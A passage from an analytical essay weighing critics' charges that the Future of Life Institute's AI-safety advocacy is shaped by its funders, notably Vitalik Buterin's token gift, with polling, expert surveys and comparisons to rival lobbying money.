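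Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also makes a version of this argument. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). FLI partly agrees, since it funds work against the concentration of power, but they disagree about whether strict regulation would reduce or increase that concentration.

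Whether FLI's money displaces work on present harms depends on which resource is scarce. It probably didn't displace much funding, because Buterin gave the tokens to reduce existential risk and there is no reason to think civil rights groups would otherwise have received them.

Public attention is harder to judge. In the spring of 2026, extinction still came last among people's worries about AI. By the autumn, according to polling quoted by thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but 80% expected widespread job losses. People seem able to worry about both extinction and jobs.

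Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, makes a stronger argument about politics. She told the Washington Post, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), that the money going to both camps has polarised the field. She argues that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If officials come to see all AI regulation as a project of the "doomers", a rule against discriminatory hiring software could fail along with a rule about superintelligence. The Trump administration had other reasons to resist regulation, including competition with China, so it is hard to say how much the donors are to blame.

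Critics and advocates also disagree about whether experts share the fear. According to the Inquirer's story, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher in a survey by AI Impacts gave roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". Both can be true, because a 10% risk at some point in the future isn't an imminent one. A critic could point out that FLI funded AI Impacts in 2023. That is a reason to check the survey's wording and response rate, but a poor reason to dismiss the results, because the respondents work for neither organization.

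### Has the charge cost FLI anything?

FLI's best-known conservative allies stayed with it after Sacks's accusation about liberal billionaires, though one would expect such a charge to scare them away. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration about four months later. FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, boasted that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

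In May 2026, soon after the Bull Moose report, the Federation of American Scientists held a gala in Washington with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to mark the end of an 18-month joint project (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). FLI had given the federation about $750,000 in 2024, so the federation's loyalty is weaker evidence than Bannon's. Later in the year, FLI announced a visit with Pope Leo XIV and held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

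None of the critics points to a vote that FLI lost because of its funding. The clearest possible loss is the support of the Heritage Foundation, whose logo is missing from the Declaration, but a policy disagreement would be enough to explain that. Muse cites Heritage scholars who argue that licensing AI developers would protect established companies, and a think tank that believes this has reason to keep its distance no matter who funds FLI.

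The attacks also came at a bad time to discredit worries about AI. Mowshowitz, who sympathises with AI safety, thinks they are getting "diminishing returns". He quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention and then had about six members of Congress drop in on a meeting planned with one. Coxon's resignation and the break-ins by AI agents could easily have hidden a modest effect of the attacks. A Republican office can also decline to meet FLI without leaving a public record, so the attacks may have done FLI some harm.

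FLI's supporters often answer the charge by pointing to larger sums on the other side. They are right about election money, since Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 and FLI can't legally spend anything on candidates. They also seem right about paid influencers. According to Pixel Envy, which cites Wired, marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video promoting Build American AI's message about China. FLI has its own programme for creators, with 30 projects and a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at that price. But the comparison is less favourable to FLI over a longer period, because the $540 million from Buterin's tokens is more than four times what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

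### Would critics have found a patron anyway?

Critics would almost certainly have attacked the funding of AI safety advocacy without Buterin's gift. Eight of the eleven critics in the sample would be unaffected by its absence. Weiss-Blatt would still have three donors to cite, and InfluenceWatch would still have Musk. Only Politico's story depends on the gift. Critics still name Bankman-Fried more often than Buterin, though he has had no money to give since FTX collapsed in 2022. OpenAI asked about Musk even where the recipients denied any connection to him.

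Critics may pass over a gift of this size because Moskovitz fits a partisan story much better than Buterin does. Bull Moose counts $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all to Democrats, while Buterin made his fortune in crypto, an industry that the Trump administration has courted. Buterin has also publicly criticised FLI's politics, so a writer who presented him as the man behind FLI would have to explain why it ignores his criticism.
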